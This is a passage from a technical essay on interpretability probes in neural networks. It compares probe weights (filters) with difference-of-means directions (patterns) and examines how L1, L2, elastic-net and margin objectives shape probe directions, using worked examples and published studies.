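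Suppose two standardized neurons have a correlation of 0.999. Adding 3 to one neuron's probe weight and subtracting 3 from the other's changes every score by three times the difference between their activations. That difference has a variance of only 0.002, so the change in the scores has a variance of 0.018, less than 2 per cent of the variance of a standardized target. This change could easily go unnoticed on a validation set, although the two weights have moved by 6 relative to each other.

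Cross-validation, the usual way of choosing λ, therefore offers limited protection. It selects the point with the best predictive performance on the path from Fisher's discriminant to the difference of means. If performance is nearly flat along a stretch of the path, chance or the researcher's grid of λ values determines the direction within that stretch.

### Known concept directions in image models

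Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, compared filters with patterns in image classifiers, using concepts they could add to an image or remove from it. They put timestamps on 1 per cent of the melanoma images in ISIC2019, a collection of skin photographs, and brightened 20 per cent of the hand X-rays from one age group in a bone-age dataset. They also generated cartoon birds whose species depended on a single body part. The true concept direction for an image was the difference between its activations with and without the concept.

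The filters were the weights of standard linear classifiers, and the pattern was the difference of means. In all 13 convolutional layers of the network VGG-16 and for all three datasets, the pattern was closer to the true direction than the weights of a support vector machine, but the support vector machine was better at separating images with the concept from images without it. Rescaling the activations brought the filters closer to the true direction, but the pattern was still closer.

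The alignment result is less surprising than it may seem, because Pahde and colleagues defined the true direction as the change in the activation when the concept appears, which is the definition of a pattern. If the concept is added to randomly selected images, the difference of means directly estimates the average of that change. The result confirms that the estimate works in real networks and that classifier weights can be a poor substitute, but it doesn't show which direction the network uses.

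Pahde and colleagues' second test used a common measure of a network's sensitivity to a concept, which checks whether the output rises when the activation moves a little along the concept direction. In a two-dimensional toy model, they set the classifier's weights to (1, −1) and the concept direction to (1, 1). These are perpendicular, so the true sensitivity is zero. They then added noise along a line and rotated the line. The measured sensitivity was zero at every angle when they used the pattern, but it varied with the angle when they used the support vector machine's weights, even though neither the model nor the concept had changed.

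A similar problem appeared in the bird networks, which had to rely on the defining body parts because nothing else predicted the species. In VGG-16 and EfficientNet-B0, the pattern gave the highest possible sensitivity score, while the filters understated the networks' reliance on the parts. In ResNet-18, every method gave the highest score.

The last test used the directions to repair networks. Pahde and colleagues retrained each network with an extra penalty on its sensitivity along the concept direction, to stop it from relying on timestamps or, in another experiment, on the band-aids that appear in some real skin photographs. They then measured what share of the evidence for the network's decision lay in the timestamp or band-aid region, with a lower share indicating a better repair.

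| Network and artifact | Before repair | Four classifiers | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, timestamp | 0.62 | 0.54–0.60 | 0.26 |
| VGG-16, band-aid | 0.51 | 0.43–0.50 | 0.31 |
| ResNet-18, timestamp | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| ResNet-18, band-aid | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| EfficientNet-B0, timestamp | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| EfficientNet-B0, band-aid | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.34 |

The four classifiers were an L1 regression, a ridge regression, a support vector machine with an L2 penalty, and a logistic regression for which the paper gives no penalty. In VGG-16, switching between classifiers mattered much less than switching from any of them to the pattern. In the other two networks, no method changed the measure much.

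Results were also mixed on images that all had the artifact. For timestamps, ResNet-18 reached 73 per cent accuracy when repaired with the pattern and 54 to 60 per cent with the classifiers, but the pattern also lowered its accuracy on clean images from 84 to 76 per cent. On brightened X-rays, the same network reached 74 per cent with logistic regression and 67 per cent with the pattern. In EfficientNet-B0, the pattern lowered accuracy on images with band-aids from 82 to 79 per cent.

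The pattern has a large advantage in VGG-16, but this doesn't show that the difference of means is better than L2 probes in general. On unscaled activations, a ridge classifier with a strong enough penalty would have given the same direction. The comparison is between the pattern and classifiers at particular penalty strengths, so readers need those strengths to tell how far along the regularization path the classifiers were.

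### Beyond the difference of means

Fel and colleagues, at the interpretability company Goodfire, measured performance along a whole path of directions. They scored each direction v, taken to have length 1, by

R²(v) × V(v)^γ

R² is the squared correlation between the concept label and the activation's position along v, and V is the variance of the activations along v. γ sets how heavily the score weights V. At γ = 0, only the correlation matters, and the best direction is Fisher's discriminant. At γ = 1, the score equals (v·Δ)²/4 for balanced classes, so the best direction is the difference of means. As γ grows above 1, the best direction turns towards the one along which the activations vary most, regardless of the label. Statisticians call this family continuum regression.

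Between γ = 0 and γ = 1, this is the ridge path under another name. Setting the derivative of the logarithm of the score to zero, while keeping the length of v at 1, gives

v ∝ (B + λI)⁻¹Δ  with  λ = γV(v)/(1 − γ)

At γ = ½, for example, the penalty strength λ equals the variance of the activations along the chosen direction. An L2 penalty thus biases the probe toward directions in which the activations vary a lot. No positive λ produces a direction with γ > 1.

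Fel and colleagues tested these directions on Waterbirds, a set of images of land birds and water birds against land or water backgrounds. In the training images, the background always matched the bird, so a classifier could succeed using the background alone. They penalized the classifier's use of the background along each direction and measured accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background. With Fisher's discriminant, this accuracy was about 61 per cent for a linear classifier and 63 per cent for a non-linear one, worse than with an ordinary logistic probe. Accuracy rose quickly as γ increased, levelled off between 1 and 2, and then fell. The non-linear classifier did about 1.5 percentage points better near γ = 1.5 than at the difference of means, while the linear one had no such gain.

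The two-neuron example shows why Fisher's discriminant did so badly. Suppose we want a classifier to ignore a concept that moves activations by (1, 0). If we make the classifier's weights perpendicular to the filter (1, −0.9), they could be (0.9, 1), and the concept still changes the score by 0.9. If we make them perpendicular to the pattern (1, 0), they become (0, 1), and the concept has no effect.

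Deleting a concept from the activations works the same way. Removing the component along the pattern removes the whole difference between the class means, so no linear probe fitted by least squares can predict the label better than chance. Removing the component along the filter instead leaves 67 per cent of the length of that difference, which another probe can use.

For this task, a range of directions around the difference of means worked about equally well, so the choice of direction did not have to be precise. A probe trained with a moderately strong L2 penalty might have done as well as an unpenalized probe converted to a pattern. But the experiment tested a use for which the theory already favours patterns, and its ranking need not carry over to detecting a concept.

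### Can a penalty make the weights interpretable?

Haufe and colleagues argued that regularization cannot make a filter interpretable. A penalty on the weights restricts the filter, but its effect on the pattern depends on the covariance of the data. A sparse filter may extract a signal that is present in every sensor, for example when one clean sensor is enough. If the signal is present in only one sensor, the filter may still have many nonzero weights because it uses the other sensors to cancel noise.

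Haufe and colleagues tested this in a simulation with 64 sensors. Each of 100 datasets had 1,000 measurements, which mixed a signal with a stronger distractor and random noise. The signal and the distractor overlapped in one corner of the sensor grid. They fitted logistic classifiers with no penalty, an L1 penalty and an L2 penalty, using cross-validation to set the penalty strength, and compared the weights with the true pattern.

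The weights' correlation with the pattern was 0.44 without a penalty, 0.65 with L1 and 0.76 with L2. The penalties therefore made the weights look more like the pattern, as the ridge path suggests. But all three filters had large weights in a corner where the signal was absent, and these weights were stable enough across datasets to pass a significance test. Converting the filters with the formula for a raised the correlation with the pattern to between 0.96 and 0.99, whatever the penalty. The covariance of each sensor with the label, which requires no classifier, did equally well. Using each sensor's correlation with the label instead, which divides the covariance by the sensor's standard deviation, lowered the correlation with the pattern to 0.87.

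When a probe fits its training labels exactly, the conversion can remove the penalty's influence entirely, because the score equals the label on every training example and regressing the activations on the score is the same as regressing them on the label. For the two activations in the earlier example, (2, 1, 0) and (−2, −1, 1), the L1 and L2 probes gave different outputs on a new activation, but both convert to the pattern (2, 1, −0.5), half the difference of means. However, this also means we learn nothing about the probe from the pattern that we couldn't have learned by averaging the activations in each class.

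Strong penalties can make the conversion misleading. In the two-neuron example, the converted pattern matches Δ exactly at λ = 0, but it is 28° away at λ = 1 and 35° away at λ = 10, because the strongly penalized score contains a lot of noise that it shares with the second neuron. The converted pattern thus moves away from Δ as λ grows, even though the raw weights approach it. Haufe and colleagues argue more generally that a pattern is only as good as the score it is computed from. They therefore recommend regularization to improve the score when data are scarce, and suggest putting the L1 penalty on the pattern itself when the pattern is believed to be sparse.

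Kia (2016), in *Interpretability of Multivariate Brain Maps in Brain Decoding*, replied that a penalty can help if researchers don't choose its strength, λ, by accuracy alone. He defined a probe's interpretability as the cosine of the angle between its weights and the true direction, averaged over repeated samples of the training data. He proposed choosing λ by a combination of interpretability and accuracy.

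His demonstration used the example from Haufe and colleagues in which only the first sensor carries the signal but the best classifier has weights (1, 2). With an L1 penalty, the most accurate setting scored 0.988 for performance and 0.45 for interpretability. A much stronger penalty set the second weight to zero, which raised interpretability to 1 and lowered performance to 0.929.

The example favours L1 because the true direction happens to lie along one of the axes. If we rotate the data by 45 degrees, a strong L1 penalty still puts all the weight on one axis, which is now 45 degrees from the true direction, and interpretability drops to 0.71. An L2 penalty of λ = 1 would give an interpretability of 0.97 and an accuracy of about 95 per cent in either set of coordinates.

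The true direction is unknown in real recordings, so when Kia applied his criterion to magnetic recordings from 16 people looking at faces and scrambled faces, he used the difference of means as a stand-in. For the first person, the new criterion raised the interpretability score from 0.26 to 0.63 and lowered performance from 0.81 to 0.78. For the second, both criteria led to the same penalty strength. One can therefore select a probe that resembles the difference of means without losing much performance. But we can't tell from these scores whether that probe is closer to the true direction than the difference of means is, because interpretability was measured against the difference of means.

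The two positions are compatible on the main point. A penalty can bring a filter closer to a pattern, but the researcher needs outside information about the pattern to know when it has. For an L2 probe on a language model, the obvious source of that information is the difference of means, which anyone who has computed it can report directly.

### When the filter is the right direction

A monitor that flags deceptive or harmful text needs to detect a concept in new activations, and cancelling noise helps it do that. In the two-neuron example, using the pattern as a probe would lower accuracy by 18 percentage points. Pahde and colleagues recommend filters for detection, including in networks that first detect a set of named concepts and then use them to classify an image. Fel and colleagues would likewise use the encoder vector of an SAE latent for detection.

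The filter can also distinguish related concepts better than the difference of means. In an earlier example, "cat" added (1, 0) to an activation and "happy" added (1, 1). Suppose that 80 per cent of the cat texts in a dataset are happy, but only 20 per cent of the other texts are. The difference of means is then (1, 0) + 0.6 × (1, 1) = (1.6, 0.6). Used as a probe, it gives "happy" a score of 2.2 and "cat" a score of 1.6. If there is little other noise, Fisher's discriminant is close to the filter (1, −1), which gives "happy" a score of 0. Strengthening the L2 penalty would move the probe from this filter towards the difference of means, making it respond more to "happy".

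The same example shows a limit of patterns. The difference of means gives the direction in which a concept moves activations only if the concept varies independently of everything else in the dataset. Fel and colleagues state this as an assumption and suggest balanced sets of contrasting examples to satisfy it. Converting a filter into a pattern has the same problem, because the regression on the score also picks up whatever is correlated with the concept.

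We still need a pattern to identify which neurons change when the concept appears, or to try to make a classifier ignore the concept. Neither the pattern nor the filter reveals how later layers use the concept. A later neuron that detects it accurately also has to cancel interference, so its input weights may look more like a filter than the difference of means.

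## The L1 penalty and claims about single neurons

The shape of the L1 penalty makes most of a probe's weights exactly zero, and small differences between neurons can determine which ones. These zeros can lead researchers to make more striking claims than they would from an L2 probe. For example, a researcher who finds nonzero weights on only ten of 4,096 neurons may wrongly conclude that the model keeps the concept in those ten.

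### Where the zeros come from

Suppose that a probe minimizes the average of ½(y − w·x)² plus λ times the sum of |wⱼ|. The residual r = y − w·x is the part of the label that the probe doesn't yet predict. If neuron j has a weight of zero, a small step away from zero can lower the loss at a rate of at most |average of xⱼr|, and it raises the penalty at a rate of λ. The weight therefore stays at zero whenever

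|average of xⱼr| ≤ λ

Under the L1 penalty, a neuron gets a nonzero weight only if it is correlated strongly enough with whatever the other neurons leave unexplained. The L2 penalty ½λ‖w‖² has no such threshold. It is flat at zero, so a small weight adds almost nothing to the penalty. The best weight is the average of xⱼr divided by λ, which is zero only if the average is zero.

With two weights, the vectors with an L1 norm of 1 form a diamond whose corners lie on the axes, and those with an L2 norm of 1 form a circle. The vectors that fit the data perfectly might form a straight line. If we inflate the diamond until it touches this line, it normally touches at a corner, where one weight is zero. If we inflate the circle instead, it touches the line at the point nearest the origin, where usually neither weight is zero.

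For any training set, at least one of the best L1 solutions has no more nonzero weights than there are examples. With 500 examples and 4,096 neurons, such a solution has at least 3,596 zero weights, or 88 per cent, even if the labels are random. An L1 probe has to be much sparser than that before its sparsity is evidence about the concept.

### Correlated neurons

Suppose that neuron 2 always fires 10 per cent more strongly than neuron 1, so x₂ = 1.1x₁, and that the probe must output x₁. Any weights with w₁ + 1.1w₂ = 1 do this. The L1 norm is 1 with all the weight on neuron 1, at (1, 0), and 0.91 with all of it on neuron 2, at (0, 0.91). Every mixture with positive weights falls in between. The L1 penalty is therefore smallest at (0, 0.91), whereas the L2 penalty is smallest at about (0.45, 0.50).

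The target in this example is neuron 1's own activation, but the L1 probe gives neuron 1 no weight. If neuron 2 fired 10 per cent more weakly than neuron 1, rather than 10 per cent more strongly, L1 would move all the weight to neuron 1. The L1 solution also depends on the choice of basis. If we rotate the axes so that the first one points along (1, 1.1), L1 puts a weight of 0.67 on that axis. In the original coordinates, this is (0.45, 0.50), which is the L2 solution.

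Real neurons are rarely exact copies, but near-copies cause similar trouble. Take two standardized neurons with a correlation of 0.95, whose covariances with the label are 0.60 and 0.58. With 100 examples, the sampling error in the gap between these covariances is larger than the gap itself, so a second sample could easily reverse them. A common compromise, the elastic net, adds the L1 and L2 penalties together. With λ = 0.3 for each penalty, the three methods give these weights:

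| Penalty | First sample | Reversed sample |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | (0.30, 0) | (0, 0.30) |
| L2 | (0.29, 0.23) | (0.23, 0.29) |
| Elastic net | (0.16, 0.10) | (0.10, 0.16) |

Two researchers who used L1 on different samples would name different neurons, while with the elastic net they would each name both neurons. The elastic net can still discard neurons. If we add a third neuron that is uncorrelated with the other two and has a covariance of 0.05 with the label, L1 and the elastic net both give it a weight of zero, while L2 gives it a weight of 0.04.

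This tendency to keep correlated neurons together is called the grouping effect, and it follows from the condition for the best weights. If both weights are positive, each satisfies

average of xⱼr = λ₁ + λ₂wⱼ

where λ₁ and λ₂ are the strengths of the L1 and L2 parts. Subtracting one neuron's equation from the other's gives

w₁ − w₂ = average of (x₁ − x₂)r / λ₂

The more similar the two neurons are, the smaller the right-hand side, and identical neurons get identical weights. Without the L2 penalty, λ₂ is zero and nothing forces the two weights to be similar.

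L1 finds the right neurons if the target is a weighted sum of a few neurons plus noise, the true weights are large enough to remain nonzero despite the noise and the shrinkage, and the irrelevant neurons don't resemble the relevant ones too closely. To check the last condition, we predict each irrelevant neuron from the relevant ones by least squares, reverse the sign of each coefficient whose neuron has a negative true weight, and add up the coefficients. The total for each irrelevant neuron must lie between −1 and 1.

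A moderate correlation is enough to break this condition. Let the target be x₁ + x₂, where the two neurons are uncorrelated and have variance 1, and let a third neuron be 0.6x₁ + 0.6x₂ plus independent noise. The coefficients add up to 1.2. At λ = 0.1, the L1 weights are (0.86, 0.86, 0.07), so the probe includes the third neuron although the target doesn't depend on it. This remains true for any smaller positive λ, however many examples the researcher collects. If the target were x₁ − x₂, the coefficients would cancel and the third neuron's weight would be zero.

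Researchers can check this condition only if they already know which neurons are relevant. There may be no true set of neurons to recover for a concept such as politeness, which people label from the text.

### The sentiment neuron

The best-known claim about a single neuron, the sentiment unit that Radford and colleagues found in 2017, began with an L1 fit. They trained a network to predict the next byte of text in 82 million Amazon reviews, then fitted an L1-penalized classifier to its 4,096 units. On a standard set of sentences from film reviews, the classifier was 91.8 per cent accurate, compared with a previous best of 90.2 per cent. It needed only a few hundred labelled sentences to beat all earlier results.

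This efficiency led them to look at individual units. On IMDB film reviews, the sentiment unit's values formed two well-separated peaks, one for positive reviews and one for negative, so a threshold on that unit alone classified them almost as accurately as a classifier using the whole layer (92.30 against 92.88 per cent).

L1 was used only to find the unit, which matters because an L1 fit on very few examples can easily pick a unit by chance. If all 4,096 units carried only independent noise, about 33 of them would still perfectly separate five positive reviews from five negative ones. But the 92.30 per cent accuracy was measured on held-out test reviews, so this unit alone is enough to classify the sentiment of most film reviews.

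The small gap between the two scores means that the other units gave a linear classifier little independent evidence. For Gaussian classes, a second unit with the same accuracy and independent noise would raise accuracy from 92.3 to about 97.8 per cent. Testing whether the other units hold copies of the same evidence would require removing the sentiment unit and fitting a new classifier to the remaining 4,095.

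The comparison also doesn't show whether the network itself uses only this unit. Fixing the unit's value changed the sentiment of the reviews the network generated, though some of the negative ones also contained positive sentences. But a network with several sentiment units could respond the same way when one of them was fixed, and still generate text normally if that unit were missing.

### Ranking neurons by their weights

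Later studies tried to find the important neurons for many concepts, usually by training a probe for each one and ranking the neurons by the size of their weights in that probe. Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, compared such rankings for grammatical and semantic categories of words, such as parts of speech. They used BERT and two related language models, each with 12 layers of 768 neurons.

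In BERT, the L1 and elastic-net rankings shared up to 64 per cent of their top neurons. The L2 ranking shared at most 29 per cent with any other method, although two random selections would have shared less than 3 per cent. Fan and colleagues then trained a new linear classifier, without a penalty, on the top neurons from each ranking. These are its accuracies for parts of speech:

| Ranking | Top 30 neurons | Top 100 neurons |
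|---|---|---|
| L1 | 93% | 96% |
| L2 | 95% | 98% |
| Difference of means | 92% | 96% |
| Random | 81% | 92% |

The L2 ranking chose mostly different neurons from the L1 ranking, and its neurons worked slightly better. Even with 100 random neurons, the classifier reached 92 per cent. A classifier can therefore identify parts of speech from many different sets of neurons, and a list of "the noun neurons" from any one probe is only one of them.

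The low overlap may not be entirely due to the shape of the penalties. Fan and colleagues used a strength of 0.01 for both, but at that setting the L1 penalty pulls every nonzero weight towards zero at a rate of 0.01, whereas the L2 penalty pulls a weight of 0.1 at a rate of only 0.002. L1 has the stronger pull on any nonzero weight below 0.5 in magnitude. This probably also explains why the elastic net, which used both penalties at 0.01, behaved much like L1.

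The ranking by difference of means shared up to 66 per cent of its top neurons with the elastic net and 55 per cent with L1. A strong L1 penalty should produce such agreement. When all the weights are zero and the classes are the same size, changing the weight of the neuron with the largest difference of means reduces the logistic loss fastest, so that neuron is the first to get a nonzero weight as the penalty weakens. L2 probes on unscaled activations also approach the difference of means under a strong penalty, so the penalty on the L2 probes here was presumably too weak to bring them close to it.

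Fan and colleagues argued that neurons chosen by several methods are more likely to matter, so they scored each method's ranking of neurons by its agreement with the other rankings. The difference of means did best overall, followed by the elastic net and L1. But the elastic net includes the L1 penalty, so the two methods raise each other's scores. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that similar methods could form a "lobby" of this kind. The order also changed between layers. In the last layer of RoBERTa, L2 scored 0.51 and L1 scored 0.35. Fan and colleagues suggest this may be because neurons in that layer are highly correlated.

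Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, had already questioned judging a neuron ranking by a probe's accuracy. They tested two classifiers on 156 combinations of language, grammatical attribute and layer in a multilingual version of BERT, and gave each classifier neurons from several rankings. In about half of these combinations, one classifier did better with random neurons, or even with a reversed ranking, than the other did with its own top neurons. High accuracy may therefore reflect a good classifier more than a good choice of neurons.

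One of the rankings came from a slightly modified elastic-net method. When limited to a few neurons, the linear classifier did better with neurons that the other method had chosen one at a time for their predictive value than with those that had the largest weights when it was fitted on all neurons. This makes sense for a filter, since a neuron may have a large weight because it cancels noise in other neurons, and it is then of little use without them.

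Antverg and Belinkov also tested whether the model uses the neurons that a ranking selects. They shifted the top neurons towards their average for another value of the attribute, such as from masculine to feminine, and counted how often the predicted word kept its stem but changed in that attribute. The ranking by difference of means usually achieved more such changes with fewer neurons than the ranking by probe weights. For Spanish number in the last layer, it reached 40 per cent with 80 neurons, while the ranking by probe weights reached 23 per cent with 150. Part of this advantage comes from the test itself, which shifts neurons further when their difference of means is larger, and this ranking selects those neurons.

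The same experiment is relevant to the sentiment neuron. Shifting the top 50 neurons for Spanish gender in layer 2 gave an error rate of 49 per cent, but setting them to zero gave an error rate of only 1 per cent. Neurons can therefore strongly affect a model's output when shifted and still be unnecessary for its normal output.

Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, used L1 more carefully. They trained probes to distinguish ordinary sentences from versions with words inserted, deleted or shuffled. To test whether a few neurons were enough, they pooled the neurons from all the layers of a model and strengthened an L1 penalty until only a chosen share of the weights was nonzero. The smallest share was 0.01 per cent, or about ten neurons. They then discarded the L1 weights and fitted a new L2 probe to the selected neurons. For comparison,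 they fitted L2 probes to 30 random sets of the same size.

The probes with about ten selected neurons worked well on BLiMP, a test of paired grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Random sets of neurons did worse, especially at the smallest sizes, but still carried some of the signal. Wang and colleagues conclude that the signal is spread over most layers, with a disproportionate share in a small subset of neurons. The finding is the gap between the selected and random neurons, not the sparsity, which they set in advance. The gap supports the claim that ten neurons can be enough for a probe, though the results for random sets suggest that other small sets might do nearly as well. The study doesn't compare the neurons that L1 selects with those that an L2 probe would rank highest.

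### Is the neuron basis a natural one?

L1 would be easier to defend if neurons were the units in which a model represents concepts. Whether they are may depend on what counts as a neuron. In a transformer, the usual design for language models, each layer reads from and adds to a running total called the residual stream. The 768 "neurons" per layer in the studies of BERT are entries of this stream. Each layer also contains a block called an MLP, which has thousands of hidden units that are also called neurons. Each of these applies a non-linear function to its own input, then adds a fixed vector, scaled by the resulting activation, to the residual stream.

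An L1 penalty means something different in the residual stream than in the MLP neurons. If we rotated the residual stream and adjusted the matrices that read from it and write to it, the model could compute the same outputs, so the stream's axes are not special by design. Rotating the MLP neurons would change the inputs to their non-linear functions, and so change what the model computes. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons, partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If so, there is more reason to use an L1 penalty when probing MLP neurons than when probing the residual stream, where most probes are fitted.

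Evidence that MLP neurons are interpretable grew in 2026. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis for tracing a model's computations as SAE latents, and that about 100 neurons were enough to control whether a verb agrees with its subject. In October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread the early evidence for superposition. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he treated each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimated that roughly 90 per cent of these halves have one main job and about 7 per cent have two related jobs.

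These figures depend partly on a judgment about sparsity. Cammarata notes that the share of neurons that respond to one thing varies with the threshold for counting weak activations and with what counts as one thing. When he considered only strong activations in some smaller samples, about 97 per cent of the neurons did not look like arbitrary mixtures.

His Goodfire colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) gave a reason to set weak activations aside in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied a model that sends each token to a few of its many groups of MLP neurons, called experts. When they set the weakest 92.2 per cent of the activations in the chosen experts to zero, the model's loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. Using a neuron's description, another model could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random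 text with 95 per cent accuracy. This result depends less on the sparsity measure, although the descriptions were most precise for strong activations. A linear probe has no such cutoff and can pick up a concept from weak activations that the descriptions cover poorly.

A small share of a model's neurons can still be a large number. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss in 23 open models and measured how many neurons each needed per token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. In the model that Tigges and colleagues had tested, the share rose to about 18 per cent once the count included an expert that is active for every token.

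An L1 probe works best if few neurons matter for one concept, and none of these measurements tests that directly. The loss experiments measure how many neurons matter for one token, and Cammarata's audits measure how many jobs one neuron has. Many neurons can matter for one concept even if each neuron has a single job. In Cammarata's example from image networks, a small network may have one neuron for cars, while a larger one has separate neurons for many kinds of car. A probe for "car" needs only one neuron in the small network but many in the large one. In the large network, a strong L1 penalty would drop the neurons for rare kinds, because each has only a small covariance with the label, and the probe would miss those cars.

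Facts in language models seem to be distributed in a similar way. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what each neuron contributes to a model's output. In about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. But they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, even though most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact. These results support treating neurons as meaningful units, but they are evidence against a fact occupying only one or two of them.

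Their count also does not rule out neurons that serve different purposes at different times. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" both for prompts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for prompts about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron has one clear effect on the output, but an L1 probe for password cracking that relied on it could also respond to texts about the Gospel unless its training examples included some.

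In a companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons by what activates them and what they contribute to the output, with no labelled examples and no penalty. These neurons usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers, but steered the model's behaviour about as well as trained methods. This fits the distinction between filters and patterns. A good detector may have to combine many neurons to cancel noise, even in a model whose individual neurons are easy to understand, while the vector a single neuron writes can be enough to change behaviour.

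## Margin objectives and the weight of extreme examples

L1 and L2 penalties act on a probe's weights, but the loss also shapes the probe's direction because it determines how much each training example counts. In the difference of means, all examples in a class count equally. The direction of a hard-margin support vector machine (SVM) instead depends only on the examples closest to the boundary between the classes.

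### Hard and soft margins

An example with score s lies at a distance of |s|/‖w‖ from the boundary. If every example scores at least 1 on the correct side, the margin is at least 1/‖w‖, so a shorter w gives a wider margin. The hard-margin SVM therefore minimizes ‖w‖² subject to

y(w·x + b) ≥ 1 for every example.

The examples that lie exactly on the margin are the support vectors. The solution always has the form

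w = α₁y₁x₁ + α₂y₂x₂ + …

where αᵢ is never negative and is zero for every example beyond the margin. Deleting those examples leaves w unchanged. Anyone who takes this w as the direction of a concept is assuming that the borderline cases reveal the concept better than the typical ones do.

Suppose that 99 of 100 positive examples have the activation (2, 0) and the last one has (0.5, 1). The 100 negative examples are their mirror images through the origin, so b = 0. The SVM's constraints are 2w₁ ≥ 1 and 0.5w₁ + w₂ ≥ 1, and the shortest vector that meets both is (0.5, 0.75), at 56° to the horizontal axis. The difference of means points along (1.985, 0.01), at 0.3°. Both directions classify all 200 examples correctly, but the SVM classifies a new activation at (1, −1) as negative, while the difference of means classifies it as positive. Adding any number of positive examples at (2, 0) would not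 change the SVM's direction. The αᵢ of the two unusual examples add up to 0.75, and those of the other 198 to only 0.06.

The soft-margin SVM lets examples fall short of the margin at a cost. It minimizes the average of max(0, 1 − ys), known as the hinge loss, plus λ‖w‖². In the example, increasing λ has this effect:

| λ | Direction of w | Angle | Score of the unusual positive |
|---|---|---|---|
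| up to 0.0067 | (0.5, 0.75) | 56° | 1 |
| 0.01 | (0.5, 0.5) | 45° | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | (0.5, 0.05) | 6° | 0.30 |
| 1 | (0.5, 0.005) | 0.6° | 0.26 |
| 2 or more | (1.985, 0.01) | 0.3° | 0.25 or less |

The direction turns because the soft margin caps the influence of each example. Krell (2015), in *Generalizing, Decoding, and Optimizing Support Vector Machine Classification*, derives this cap, which is αᵢ ≤ 1/(2λn) for n examples in the notation used here. Holding the direction at 56° requires an αᵢ of 0.375 for each of the two unusual examples, which the cap allows only while λ is at most 0.0067. When λ reaches 1.985, all 200 examples are at the cap, so they count equally and w points along the difference of means.

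Krell also notes that w is the difference between two class prototypes, each essentially an average of the examples that are hard to tell apart from the other class. Softening the margin brings more examples into each average until it includes the whole class. A common variant squares the hinge loss, which removes the cap on αᵢ. Each αᵢ then grows in proportion to how far its example falls short of the margin, so a badly mislabelled example can have a large influence.

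### The case for a large margin

A disturbance shorter than the margin cannot push any training example across the boundary. In the example, the SVM has a margin of 1.11 and the difference of means has a margin of 0.51. But the SVM also brings the typical examples closer to the boundary, from 2 to 1.11. If we add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each neuron, the SVM misclassifies 1.3 per cent of both kinds of example. The difference of means misclassifies 16 per cent of the unusual kind and almost none of the typical kind, so its overall error rate is lower, at 0.16 per cent.

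Whether the SVM is the better choice depends on what the unusual example is. If it is a rare form of deception that a monitor must not miss, the SVM is the better detector. A strong L1 penalty tends to drop neurons that matter only for rare kinds of a concept, whereas a hard margin keeps them even if the training set contains only one case. But if the example is mislabelled, or differs from the others in some irrelevant way, the SVM's direction will reflect that error or difference.

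Evidence from image models favours averages for estimating how a concept moves activations. In the network VGG-16, *From Hope to Safety* (Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues, 2023) measured alignment with the true direction at over 90 per cent for the pattern and under 60 per cent for SVMs and other classifiers.

There is also a general argument for large margins. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) explains that standard theorems give a tighter bound on a linear classifier's error on new data when the margin is larger. These theorems concern accuracy, so they don't imply that a large-margin direction is closer to the one the model uses.

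### Training without a penalty

A researcher might fit a logistic probe without a penalty to try to avoid such assumptions. On separable data, the probe's weights keep growing for as long as training continues, but their direction can still converge.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that it settles on the hard-margin SVM. In gradient descent, each example pulls w towards classifying it more confidently, and for large scores the strength of the pull is about e^(−ys). An example with a score of 5 therefore pulls about 150 times as hard as one with a score of 10. As the weights grow, all the scores grow with them, and the examples with the lowest scores come to dominate. After t steps the weights are

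w(t) = ŵ log t + remainder

where ŵ is the SVM solution and the remainder stays bounded for almost all datasets.

The theorem holds for any starting point if the classes are separable, the step size is fixed and small enough, and the loss is smooth and falls off exponentially for large scores, as the logistic loss does. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018) showed in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that the result fails for losses with much heavier tails. If training treats the constant b as the weight on an extra input that always equals 1, the limit minimizes ‖w‖² + b², which differs slightly from the standard SVM objective.

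Convergence is extremely slow. The training loss falls in proportion to 1/t, but the distance between the probe's direction and its limit typically falls only in proportion to 1/log t, so halving that distance takes roughly the square of the number of steps. If we start at w = 0 in the 200-example dataset and use a step size of 1, the direction changes as follows:

| Steps | Angle (limit 56°) |
|---|---|
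| 1 | 0.3° |
| 10 | 1° |
| 100 | 4° |
| 1,000 | 12° |
| 10,000 | 21° |
| 1,000,000 | 34° |

The probe classifies every training example correctly after the first step. After 1,000 steps its average loss is below 0.001, but its direction is still much closer to the difference of means than to the SVM's direction. If the classes are the same size, the first step from zero always points along the difference of means, because every example has equal weight in the gradient. Stopping early therefore has much the same effect as a strong L2 penalty.

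Many researchers stop training when the loss on held-out data starts to rise. Soudry and colleagues warn against this, because growing weights increase the loss on the remaining mistakes even while the number of mistakes falls. In their image-classification example, the held-out loss more than doubled between epochs 50 and 4,000 while the error rate fell from 12.4 to 8.9 per cent. A probe stopped this way may be far from the maximum margin, and the number of training steps then acts like a regularization penalty whose strength is not reported.

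### How Adam changes the direction

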